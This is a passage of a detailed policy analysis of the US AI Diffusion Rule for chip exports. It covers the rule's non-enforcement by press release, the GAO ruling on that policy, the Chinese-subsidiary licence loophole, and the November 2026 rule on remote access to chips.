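The caps, the 50%, 25% and 7% limits, and the restriction on training outside the partner group served mainly to keep computing power in the United States and allied countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described one aim as "keeping frontier training at home". Training a badly aligned model in Virginia rather than Warsaw makes it safer only if American officials are better placed to examine it or stop it. BIS's one safety argument for the limits was that slower diffusion would leave time to understand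 each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread. But that time is useful only if somebody studies the models, and the rule did not require developers to let anyone do so.

If BIS had dropped the national caps, it would have needed another inducement or a direct legal duty to get companies to meet the safety conditions. A middle-group company would have accepted audits, customer lists and windowless server halls mainly to escape the national cap. BIS itself described the caps as encouragement to meet the operators' conditions.

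### The dispute over the rule

The case for the rule was that the United States could use its lead in chips to set the terms on which AI spread. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a RAND paper, Heim (2025) asks whether export controls can create an American-led AI ecosystem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* argues that they can, because operator status would keep American and allied firms the preferred builders of data centres and give middle-group firms a reason to cut ties with Chinese suppliers. It also warns that America's lead won't last forever, because China is investing heavily in making its own chips.

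As that warning suggests, the dispute seems to me to depend mainly on how soon buyers would have had a good alternative to American chips.

Under the caps, American companies would have lost some sales but few customers if a Chinese alternative to their chips was still years away. If one was close, every refused order would have helped a Chinese competitor establish itself.

According to Fortune (2025), the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association said the rule would hurt American chipmakers by ceding strategic markets. Nvidia, which earns more from chip sales abroad than at home, had lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule. On the day of the announcement, it called the rule "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. It also argued that the government had, until then, wisely refrained from dictating how companies design and sell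 mainstream computers.

The complaint about mainstream computers was weak, because the rule let exporters ship chips not designed or marketed for data centres to almost every country without a licence. The complaint about secrecy was stronger. Although Congress allows BIS to write export controls without public comment, this rule reorganised a worldwide market, and BIS invited comments only after issuing it. BIS also did little to answer worries about cost. It expected 800 additional filings, which would take 1,200 hours even at an hour and a half each, the longest time it gave for any type of filing. Its estimate covered paperwork but not the cost of securing data centres.

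The rule might have burdened smugglers less than honest buyers. Small orders did not count towards the national cap, as Tom's Hardware noted, so 30 apparently unrelated front companies could together have bought 51,000 H100s a year. Each company would have left BIS a certificate and a trail, but BIS would have needed enough investigators to follow them up.

Fortune reported that Microsoft and Oracle also lobbied against the rule. Cloud companies had reason to dislike it, since it would have limited where they could build and the 180-day notice would have slowed them down. But universal status would have given the largest of them a single approval for most of the world, while their middle-group competitors would have had to apply country by country and work under fixed caps.

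Governments in the middle group resented being ranked, and the ranking divided the European Union's single market. Supporters could reply that the caps were generous for most countries, that governments could negotiate higher ones, and that operators could exceed them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicted that these countries would slowly drift away from American suppliers rather than openly rebel. It also pointed out that a developer could escape the control on model weights by publishing them. This is a perverse incentive from a safety standpoint, since nobody can secure or recall published weights.

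By May 2025 the new administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule and replace it with a simpler framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Much of the rule's complexity came from exceptions that made it milder. A shorter rule would have had to let more chips go unexamined, refuse more orders, or leave more to officials' judgement.

### A deadline in the next presidency

BIS announced the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before the change of president, and it took legal effect that day. Companies could use some of the new exceptions immediately but had until May 15 to comply with most requirements. The main security conditions, on data centres, model weights and staff, were not due until January 15, 2026.

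BIS said it delayed compliance so that companies could study the rule and comment on it. The delay also meant that 115 of the 120 days between publication and the main deadline fell during President Trump's term. He could drop the rule before BIS had used it to refuse anyone a chip and before most companies had organised their business around it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was inconsistent about which exports counted towards the national caps during the transition. The rule's preamble counted exports from January 13, while BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave January 1. The regulation itself counted only chips that BIS had licensed. A Polish buyer who hurried to import chips in March, before a licence was required, could not have been sure whether they would count towards Poland's cap.

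Some lawyers expected the policy to survive the change of president. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) told clients on January 30 that the concerns behind the rule would still motivate Trump's officials, and advised them to start building compliance procedures. It is unknown how many did so, and no company seems to have published what it spent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's docket shows 67 public comments, which at least suggests that companies and others put work into studying the rule. They had less reason to begin expensive security work, because the deadline for it was a year away and the rule's future was in doubt.

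To prepare for the rule, BIS put up a web page to track each country's use of its cap, and *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* gave exporters instructions for entering small orders in the electronic filing system under a new code. On May 13, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

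## Eighteen months of non-enforcement, May 2025 to November 2026

On May 13, 2025, BIS set the Diffusion Rule aside with a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The bureau said it planned to formalise the rescission in a regulation and promised a replacement rule later. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

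The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, until a new chip rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For 555 days, longer than the 2023 executive order lasted, the United States had a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips that the responsible agency had publicly promised not to enforce.

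### "Initiated" or "announced"

BIS issued the press release in two versions. In the PDF, dated May 12, the Commerce Department "initiated" a rescission, and on the web page it "announced" one. The law firm Akin used "initiated" in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), then added a note on May 16 that BIS had published an updated release, so BIS may have changed the web page's wording after a few days.

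The difference matters because an agency that has initiated a repeal has yet to complete it, while one that announces a repeal may already have done so. Many readers thought the repeal was complete. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department "has rescinded" the rule, when it had not.

BIS could have formally repealed the rule quickly, because it did not have to invite comments first. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) records that on September 29, 2025, BIS formally rescinded most of an earlier interim final rule on firearms exports. That autumn it also issued and then suspended the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. The law firm mentions staff turnover and a long government shutdown as reasons why BIS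 was slow in this period, but BIS still managed these two actions. The repeal was more likely delayed because officials wanted to publish it together with a replacement and could not agree on one.

### Senator Warren's question

On November 19, 2025, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The act lets Congress void rules and requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress and GAO before it can take effect. BIS had not sent the press release to either, so if it was a rule, the non-enforcement policy had never lawfully taken effect.

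GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) sets out the two main arguments Commerce made in its response of January 30, 2026. First, the department said the release only marked the start of a rulemaking. It relied on a test that a federal appeals court applied in 2018, under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Second, it said the instruction to staff only told the public how BIS would use the discretion that all agencies have to choose which violations to pursue. GAO had previously found two such choices exempt from the act: a Justice Department order to prosecute everyone who crossed the border illegally, and the end of a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico to wait for their hearings.

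GAO published its decision, B-337935, on May 12, 2026, a day short of a year after the press release. It agreed with Commerce about the planned rescission because the department had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule, so Congress had no final repeal to review.

GAO ruled against Commerce on non-enforcement. It held that the court's test governs when a private party may sue, not when Congress may review an agency's actions. The instruction to staff was not provisional, because BIS had not asked for comments on it or described any later stage at which it might change. The instruction applied to every exporter, looked to the future and changed policy, so it met the legal definition of a rule.

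The harder question was whether an exception applied. The act excludes rules about an agency's own procedures if they do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. In 2024 GAO had applied this exception to a twelve-month Education Department policy of not reporting student borrowers who missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money, interest still accrued, and the penalties were due to return when the year ended. BIS, by contrast, set no end date and treated the rule's licences, reports and exceptions as though they no longer existed. GAO thought this was closer to a January 2026 case, in which the credit union regulator announced in a press statement that some credit unions could stop reporting their income from overdraft fees. Commerce had also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace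 and third parties".

A critic could still object that GAO was inconsistent. If the Diffusion Rule remained law, exporters had the same duties after the press release as before, just as migrants had the same duties under the Justice Department's order. GAO answers that refusing to apply a rule to anybody differs from deciding which offenders to pursue first. That seems right about how companies behave. An exporter who knows that BIS has limited staff still has to worry about being caught, while one who has read the agency head's blanket promise not to enforce the rule does not. But the difference is one of degree, and an administration could get much of the same effect by giving a rule very low priority without issuing a press release.

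### What Congress did

GAO cannot make an agency submit a rule, and the Congressional Review Act largely prevents courts from reviewing such disputes. BIS had still not submitted the press release by June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record on May 18 (*U.S. Government Accountability Office Opinion Letter*, 2026). This can have practical effect. *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that a resolution to void a rule has a fast track through the Senate. Members of Congress have relied on GAO findings to use that procedure against rules that agencies had not submitted to Congress. The American Action Forum, a think tank that tracks these votes, lists six decisions on federal land that the Interior Department under Biden had not treated as rules. GAO found that they were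 rules, and Congress voided all six in 2025.

Nobody in Congress seems to have introduced a resolution against the press release, probably because it would have needed the signature of the president whose officials wrote the release, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. The president was glad to sign the repeal of the six land decisions, but those came from a previous administration. Even if a resolution against the press release had taken effect, it would only have voided the promise not to enforce the rule, and could not have made BIS open an investigation.

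In March 2026, Warren and ten other Democratic senators tried this route against BIS's suspension of the Affiliates Rule, introducing *S.J. Res. 112* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to void the suspension. They didn't need a GAO opinion first because BIS had suspended the rule through a regulation and submitted that regulation to Congress. BIS used a press release for the Diffusion Rule instead, which avoided a vote on the policy for at least a year, whether or not BIS intended it.

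The decision mattered more to exporters than to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised them that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, that no valid action had exempted anyone from it, and that they should keep checking transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute, so it could bring one over a June 2025 shipment until June 2030, well into the next presidency. The firm also pointed to General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to sell, finance, service or otherwise handle goods they know were exported in violation of the rules. An unlicensed sale could therefore create risks for companies that later dealt with the same chips.

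A company in that position would have a good defence, since it relied on the agency's public promise. The risk of prosecution for an ordinary sale to a Polish cloud company, for example, was probably small. But companies that had planned to use the rule's new licence exceptions also faced uncertainty. GAO noted that non-enforcement had suspended those exceptions too, so the agency was acting as if they were gone although they were still in the regulations.

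### The draft that lasted fifteen days

Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, under which BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issue a more streamlined framework for exporting American AI technology securely. BIS published neither the rescission nor the new framework during the rest of 2025.

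On February 26, 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations listed a submission from BIS called "AI Action Plan Implementation". BIS had sent it as a final rule, which suggests that it intended to put the rule into force without a round of public comment. A week later Reuters saw a document describing what officials were considering, and Alper and Nellis reported these conditions:

| Size of installation | Condition under discussion |
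|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software to stop them joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possibly visits from American export control officials |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The administration had criticised the Diffusion Rule for demoting dozens of countries to a second tier. Its own draft removed the tiers by requiring licences for exports to allies too. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), companies would have needed permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, a German company ordering 20,000 H100s would only have had to sign a certificate, while a Polish one would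 have faced a national cap. Under the draft, both would have needed their governments to give assurances to Washington, and the reports mention no national cap.

Parts of the draft would have served safety better than the rule it was meant to replace. The Diffusion Rule had relied on certificates to keep front companies from pooling small orders, and software that stops small groups of chips from joining a cluster would have made pooling harder. Visits to large sites would have given officials better evidence than a company's own statements. But the draft did not cover model weights. Under the largest tier, as Reuters described it, a country could have met the condition by investing in American data centres, which does nothing to secure the chips it receives.

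Saif Khan, a former Biden national security official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the rule could help stop chips from being diverted to China and make the largest supercomputers more secure. He also thought its global reach raised the concern that the administration wanted leverage over allies. Commerce did little to ease that concern in a public statement on March 5, which called Biden's rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and said officials were discussing how to formalise the approach taken with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both countries had agreed to invest in the United States in return for chips.

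BIS withdrew the draft on Friday, March 13, fifteen days after notice of it appeared. The official withdrawal notice gave no reason, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. An American official told Reuters that the text had never been more than a draft. A former official told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration about how to achieve AI supremacy and deal with the security risks.

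That is one unnamed person's opinion, but later reporting supports it. *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Hawkins, Bloomberg, June 2026) described months of wrangling inside the administration over whether China should be able to buy leading-edge technology. Officials had drafted two replacements for Biden's framework and published neither. The bureau then planned, according to Miller & Chevalier, to repeal the rule formally by the end of the fiscal year on September 30, 2026, but missed that date by seven weeks.

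### How an older control came into doubt

The delay mattered more because the Diffusion Rule, besides adding new controls, had reorganised old ones, including one that was central to American policy on China. The problem arose in four steps, which can be traced through BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

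1. From November 17, 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever that company operated. A Malaysian subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba was covered, and a Malaysian-owned company next door was not. BIS placed this control in section 744.23 of the export regulations, among its restrictions on particular users.
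2. In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule introduced a licence requirement for the more powerful of two categories of chip, whatever the destination and whoever the buyer. The Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia was now covered along with everyone else. BIS took the older requirement for these chips out of section 744.23 and made it part of the new worldwide one in section 742.6.
3. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It did not move the older requirement back.
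4. The only text that now required a licence for Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary was a clause that BIS had publicly said it would not enforce.

A formal repeal could have avoided this by restoring the regulations as they stood before January 2025, but a press release cannot restore deleted text. The result was also perverse. On a literal reading, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the more powerful ones. This was because BIS had moved the requirement only for the more powerful chips and left the requirement for the weaker category in section 744.23, which the press release did not affect.

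Two things limited the problem. According to Hawkins, licence requirements for 45 countries, including China and most of the Middle East, dated from 2023 and did not depend on the Diffusion Rule. The doubt concerned Chinese-owned companies in the rest of the world, including Singapore and Malaysia. Nvidia and its competitor AMD also could not use the gap themselves, because each was under separate restrictions. Nvidia told Reuters that Commerce had imposed a licence requirement on it by letter. But neither company's restrictions bound the firms that build their chips into servers, which is how most customers buy them.

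### Whether there was a gap

"The floodgates have quietly opened", an unsigned paper written outside the administration and dated May 29, 2026, brought the problem to officials' attention. It argued that the United States now had effectively no restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips. That was an exaggeration, since the controls on shipments to China remained, but the paper spread through the government over the weekend. On Sunday, May 31, BIS published its guidance. The agency wrote that exporters had asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies abroad, and that "the answer is yes".

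BIS maintains that there was never a gap, because the licence requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and the bureau's non-enforcement policy never covered it. A BIS official told Bloomberg that anyone who shipped chips to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence before the guidance had broken the law. Some companies had behaved as if the control applied, for instance by seeking licences to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. Trade lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that the guidance was more a clarification than a new restriction, though China's commerce ministry denounced it as an abuse of export controls. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the loophole as a "social media story".

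The intention behind the press release also favours BIS. In it, Kessler promised to keep American technology away from adversaries, and on the same day BIS issued guidance warning companies about the use of American chips to train Chinese models. It is hard to believe that the same officials meant to give Alibaba access to the best chips.

The other side relies on what BIS wrote. In 2026 BIS described its policy as a decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements", but in the May 2025 release it had instructed staff not to enforce the rule, without that limit. BIS also did not tell exporters in that release which parts of section 742.6 were old and which were new. Some Trump officials and export control practitioners told Bloomberg privately that the duty to seek a licence for these sales was not in effect until May 31, 2026. Chris McGuire, a former State Department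 official, also said the loophole had let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without a licence.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the law and its enforcement as the same thing. BIS has the better legal argument, though it rests on the awkward fact that the agency's own press release repealed nothing. The clause in section 742.6 therefore still required a licence for the Chinese subsidiary. By the same reasoning, it also required one for a Malaysian or Polish buyer, unless an exception applied. On enforcement, the critics are right that an exporter reading the press release in 2025 had good grounds to think BIS would not enforce the requirement on such sales. The 2023 control was legally durable throughout, but its operational durability depended on how each exporter interpreted the press release.

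The guidance resolved this by making enforcement depend on the customer. BIS would enforce the licence requirement in section 742.6 when the buyer's ultimate parent was in China, Macau or an embargoed country, and continue not to enforce it for everyone else. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed on June 17 that this covered products containing the chips as well as the chips themselves. The confirmation mattered because server builders had the most opportunity to use the gap.

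It is still disputed whether BIS confirmed the loophole in writing. The unsigned paper claimed, without evidence, that in spring 2026 BIS had given a company a written advisory opinion confirming that it needed no licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese customers in most countries. The BIS official called this false. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official said the bureau was reviewing its records. If such a letter exists, it would badly damage BIS's claim that it had enforced the control all along.

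### Evidence of sales

No public record shows a particular shipment that went through the gap. Hawkins reported that officials were looking into whether companies had used it, and that it was unclear whether any sales had occurred. The only estimate of scale comes from one person in the chip industry with deep knowledge of supply chains, who told Freifeld and Potkin at Reuters that the chips numbered in the hundreds of thousands. McGuire thought Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying at scale.

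Other outlets made this sound more certain. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* put the estimate in its headline, though it too seems to rest on a single source, perhaps the same one. Asia Times wrote in a caption that Chinese firms' overseas units had bought high-end servers "freely". These reports repeat the claim without adding evidence. Finding Chinese companies training models in Malaysian data centres would not prove much either, because until November 2026 they could rent chips there from non-Chinese owners.

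If the estimate is roughly right and the number was 200,000 chips, each only as fast as an H100, the total would be four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country in ordinary licences through 2027. Blackwell chips are faster than that. Networked together at 40% of an H100's peak speed, 200,000 chips could pass 10^26 operations in about 15 days. But the estimate comes from one unnamed person and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and Nvidia says its partners consistently acted as though no loophole existed.

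The guidance did not recover any chips that had already shipped. BIS told genuine data centre operators that they could continue to use, store and service the chips they had until further notice. This sensibly avoided disrupting companies that had done nothing wrong, and is also consistent with BIS thinking that some of these chips were already in place. A year of doubt about a hardware control can have effects that last as long as the chips do.

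### The rule for chip factories

The same press release may have weakened a second control, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which the May 2026 guidance did not directly address. BIS had issued this rule the day after publishing the Diffusion Rule, and aimed it at companies such as TSMC and Samsung that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. It had emerged in 2024 that TSMC made millions of processors for a customer that passed them to the Chinese company Huawei. The rule required manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip belonged to the most tightly controlled category unless its designer was approved or the manufacturer could show otherwise.

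That presumption matters only if chips in the category need a licence. For sales to most of the world, the Diffusion Rule imposed that requirement. Khan, who had worked on both rules, told Bloomberg that by not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, the administration had arguably nullified the rule that created the presumption. A factory might still have to presume that a customer's chip was in the controlled category, but the presumption would not trigger a licence requirement in a country outside the older controls.

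Restoring the headquarters test would help only in part, because it applies to openly Chinese customers such as Tencent. The due diligence rule was meant to catch front companies, which look like ordinary businesses from other countries, and McGuire said the guidance left that problem unsolved. BIS denied that a second gap existed, pointing out that it had not rescinded any part of the due diligence rule. That is true but does not address Khan's complaint, which was about the other rule.

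In June BIS was considering further guidance on the point. On July 23, 2026, Warren invoked the export control statute to demand the bureau's documents on both loopholes, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She complained that BIS "had every opportunity to fix this loophole and has yet to act". The bureau revised the foundry rule in the same November regulation that removed most of the Diffusion Rule.

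## The November 2026 chip rule: what it repealed, kept and added

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, three days after its release. It repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, but its main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. It also introduced licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Most other countries can now buy chips more freely than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed.

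The rule uses "super intelligence" to mean AI throughout because a recent executive order requires this wording. The term does not limit the rule to unusually capable systems.

### What BIS removed and kept

The investment writer Gayed (2026) lists the deletions provision by provision in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The law firm Morrison Foerster identifies two important parts that BIS kept.

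| Part of the Diffusion Rule | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement for advanced chips sent to any country | Removed; BIS restored the older requirements, which cover about 45 countries |
| Country groups and national caps | Removed |
| Exceptions for partner countries and small orders | Removed |
| Approved data-centre operators, with their security conditions and reports | Removed |
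| Control on closed model weights | Removed |
| Exception for chips in manufacture or storage | Kept |
| American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips sent anywhere | Kept |

According to Gayed's list, BIS removed the whole scheme for approved data centres. If that is right, BIS also ended the simpler version it created in 2024, before the Diffusion Rule, and can no longer use the scheme to offer faster shipments in return for better security.

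According to the legal news site JD Supra, the manufacturing exception lets companies send chips to private firms abroad for development, production or storage before delivery, as long as the final customers are not from China or another embargoed country. Without it, a firm in Malaysia might need a licence to receive chips for servers it was building for a German customer.

Jurisdiction over foreign-made chips matters more. Companies such as Nvidia have their chips made mostly in Taiwan, so many never pass through the United States, but American export law still covers them because factories make them with American technology. The Diffusion Rule extended this coverage to chips "destined to any location worldwide", as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. BIS needed to keep that scope because its new control on rented chips applies to data centres in any foreign country.

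The repeal also means that exporters no longer have to choose between following a regulation and relying on a press release that said it would not be enforced. A company selling to Poland can now follow the regulation. Repealing a rule does not ordinarily excuse earlier breaches, so sales made during the non-enforcement period probably still carry a small legal risk.

### Renting chips without importing them

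BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

The Japanese company Datasection shows how large this business could become. A report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC describes contracts worth more than $1.2 billion, tied to the Chinese company Tencent through a third party. They covered much of Datasection's first 15,000 Blackwell chips, all in Japan.

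BIS has not declared cloud computing an export. Instead, it attached a licence requirement to the chips, depending on who will use them. "Chinese companies" here means those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The control works as follows:

1. A company sending advanced chips abroad needs a licence if it knows that the data centre receiving them will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability.
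2. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share work as a unit.
3. BIS decides each application case by case.
4. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original sale.
5. A data centre that already served such customers before November 19 must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

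American export law normally does not cover a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot rely on this exclusion when they know the chips are going to a use the new control covers.

The threat in the fifth step is probably vague because BIS can regulate only the movement of goods and changes in their use. A chip that arrived two years ago and still serves the same tenant has neither moved nor changed use since, so BIS is threatening the data centre's next shipment instead. That threat should work on an operator that wants to expand, but much less on one that is content with the chips it has.

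The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the size at which the 2023 executive order would have made owners report a cluster. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold is far too low to single out frontier training. It better fits BIS's stated aim of denying Chinese companies computing power for running advanced models as well as training them. Even if Datasection's chips were only as fast as H100s, the whole batch would be almost 20 times the threshold.

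A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because chips in a training run constantly exchange data, and a network fast enough to join the sites would probably make them count as linked. But the company could easily divide the work of answering users' questions among the sites.

BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because it did not think they posed the same threat. This exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can run recommender systems or develop AI models, and some companies, such as the online retailer Alibaba, do both. An operator would have to examine a customer's workloads to tell whether it was using the exemption honestly.

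The control covers only data centres abroad. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, nobody has exported them, so the licence requirement does not apply. Commerce's unfinished 2024 rule on foreign cloud customers would have made American providers report some of this use.

### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

The separate licence requirement for the five countries applies regardless of who will use the chips. BIS said these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

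Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions how BIS chose the countries. Malaysia and Singapore are the easiest to explain, since both had featured in the dispute over sales to Chinese subsidiaries. Japan is not on the list despite the Datasection contracts, but that is consistent with BIS's use of separate controls. The country licences are meant to stop buyers from passing chips on, while the control on rented computing applies everywhere abroad, including Japan.

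Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent need no licence to receive chips in the five countries, provided that monthly reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the American companies must file them, but according to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must do so. Gayed gives December 1 as the start of the first reporting cycle.

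The exclusion removes only the country licence requirement. If an American company let Alibaba use 1,000 H100s at its data centre in Malaysia, shipping chips to the data centre would still require a licence under the control on rented computing.

This is much less restrictive than universal operator status under the Diffusion Rule, which limited where an American company could build and imposed security conditions. Under the new rule, the American company's supplier files a report, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. Gayed welcomes this as an advantage for American companies in fast-growing cloud markets, in an article that also recommends Nvidia's shares.

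The security argument for treating American companies differently is that American officials can more easily question and punish a company based in the United States. But an American parent company does not make a building in Malaysia secure, and BIS dropped the standards that would have required the building's operator to protect it.

### The two rules compared

If the Polish cloud company from the earlier example ordered its 20,000 H100s today, it would need no licence, certificate or operator status unless the seller knew that Chinese companies would be using more than about 760 of the chips. BIS would receive no special notice of the purchase. A Malaysian company placing the same order would need a licence for all 20,000, whereas the small-order exception would have let it buy 1,700 a year without one. An American company building the same data centre in Malaysia would need no licence,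 but BIS would get monthly reports on the shipments.

| Function | Diffusion Rule, had BIS enforced it | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who buys many chips abroad | Certificates, licence applications or operators' reports, for most of the world | Licence applications for about 50 countries; monthly reports on American buyers in five of them |
| Knowing who rents chips abroad | Customer lists from operators with national status | Licence applications for data centres serving Chinese companies above 12 million TPP |
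| Knowing about chips in the United States | Twice-yearly reports from approved operators | None |
| Knowing about training runs and red-team results | None | None |
| Protecting closed model weights | Licences, plus security conditions for storage abroad | None |
| Securing data centres | Detailed conditions for approved operators | No general standard, though BIS can attach conditions to a licence |
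| Stopping a purchase | Refusal, caps or loss of approved status | Refusal in about 50 countries, or in any foreign country if Chinese companies will use enough of the chips |
| Stopping a training run | Approved operators needed permission for the largest runs outside partner countries | No direct power; BIS can only refuse chips |

BIS receives the filings under both rules, so the November rule did not create a channel to officials whose main job is AI safety.

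The most useful thing the rule restored was some of BIS's knowledge of large clusters abroad. Licence requirements now cover the five countries as well as most of the Middle East, where the older requirements had always applied. BIS will not automatically learn of a cluster in Poland, Mexico or Switzerland. It also will not receive the certificates that the largest buyers in partner countries would have sent, or the reports in which approved American companies would have disclosed their domestic chips.

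BIS should learn more than before about computing power used by Chinese companies and others from embargoed countries. The Diffusion Rule restricted buyers in partner countries from renting out computing power only when the amount was enough to train a model covered by the weights control. The new threshold of 760 H100s is much lower. But BIS will get the information through licence applications, and if it refuses nearly all of them, data centres will have little reason to apply. The applications also cover only these users, so a Korean or French developer could train an equally dangerous model without appearing in them.

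The loss of the weights control and its security conditions matters more for safety than the loss of the national caps. A developer can now store the weights of its most capable closed model abroad without a licence under that control or the security standards that came with it. Developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights, but those reasons reflect only their own losses from a theft, not the harm to others. The repeal does remove one incentive to release a dangerous model, because developers can no longer escape an export control by publishing the weights.

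The November rule replaced the old licence requirement for chips going to most buyers in Malaysia or Brazil 555 days after the announcement that BIS would not enforce it. The rule does not replace the weights control or the general security conditions.

### Why it came in November

Officials were working on a rule for rented computing power before the scandal that dominated the news when the rule appeared. AsiaAI.FYI's *U.S. Cloud Controls* (2026), based on a Korean report, described the plan on August 29 and expected regulations that autumn. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* later cited two people familiar with the process and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

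The scandal concerned Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reported for the Associated Press that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive the week before the release, following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

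Given the August report, the affair cannot have started the work on rented computing, but it may have hurried the rule's release and influenced its contents. Morrison Foerster says companies had generally expected some of the changes but not others, and a suspected case of diversion through Singapore would have strengthened the argument for the five-country licences. This is only an inference from the timing.

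Members of Congress from both parties were also pressing the administration. In July, Senator Warren had demanded documents about the earlier loopholes, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule on the day of its release and said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

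### A BIS rule written elsewhere

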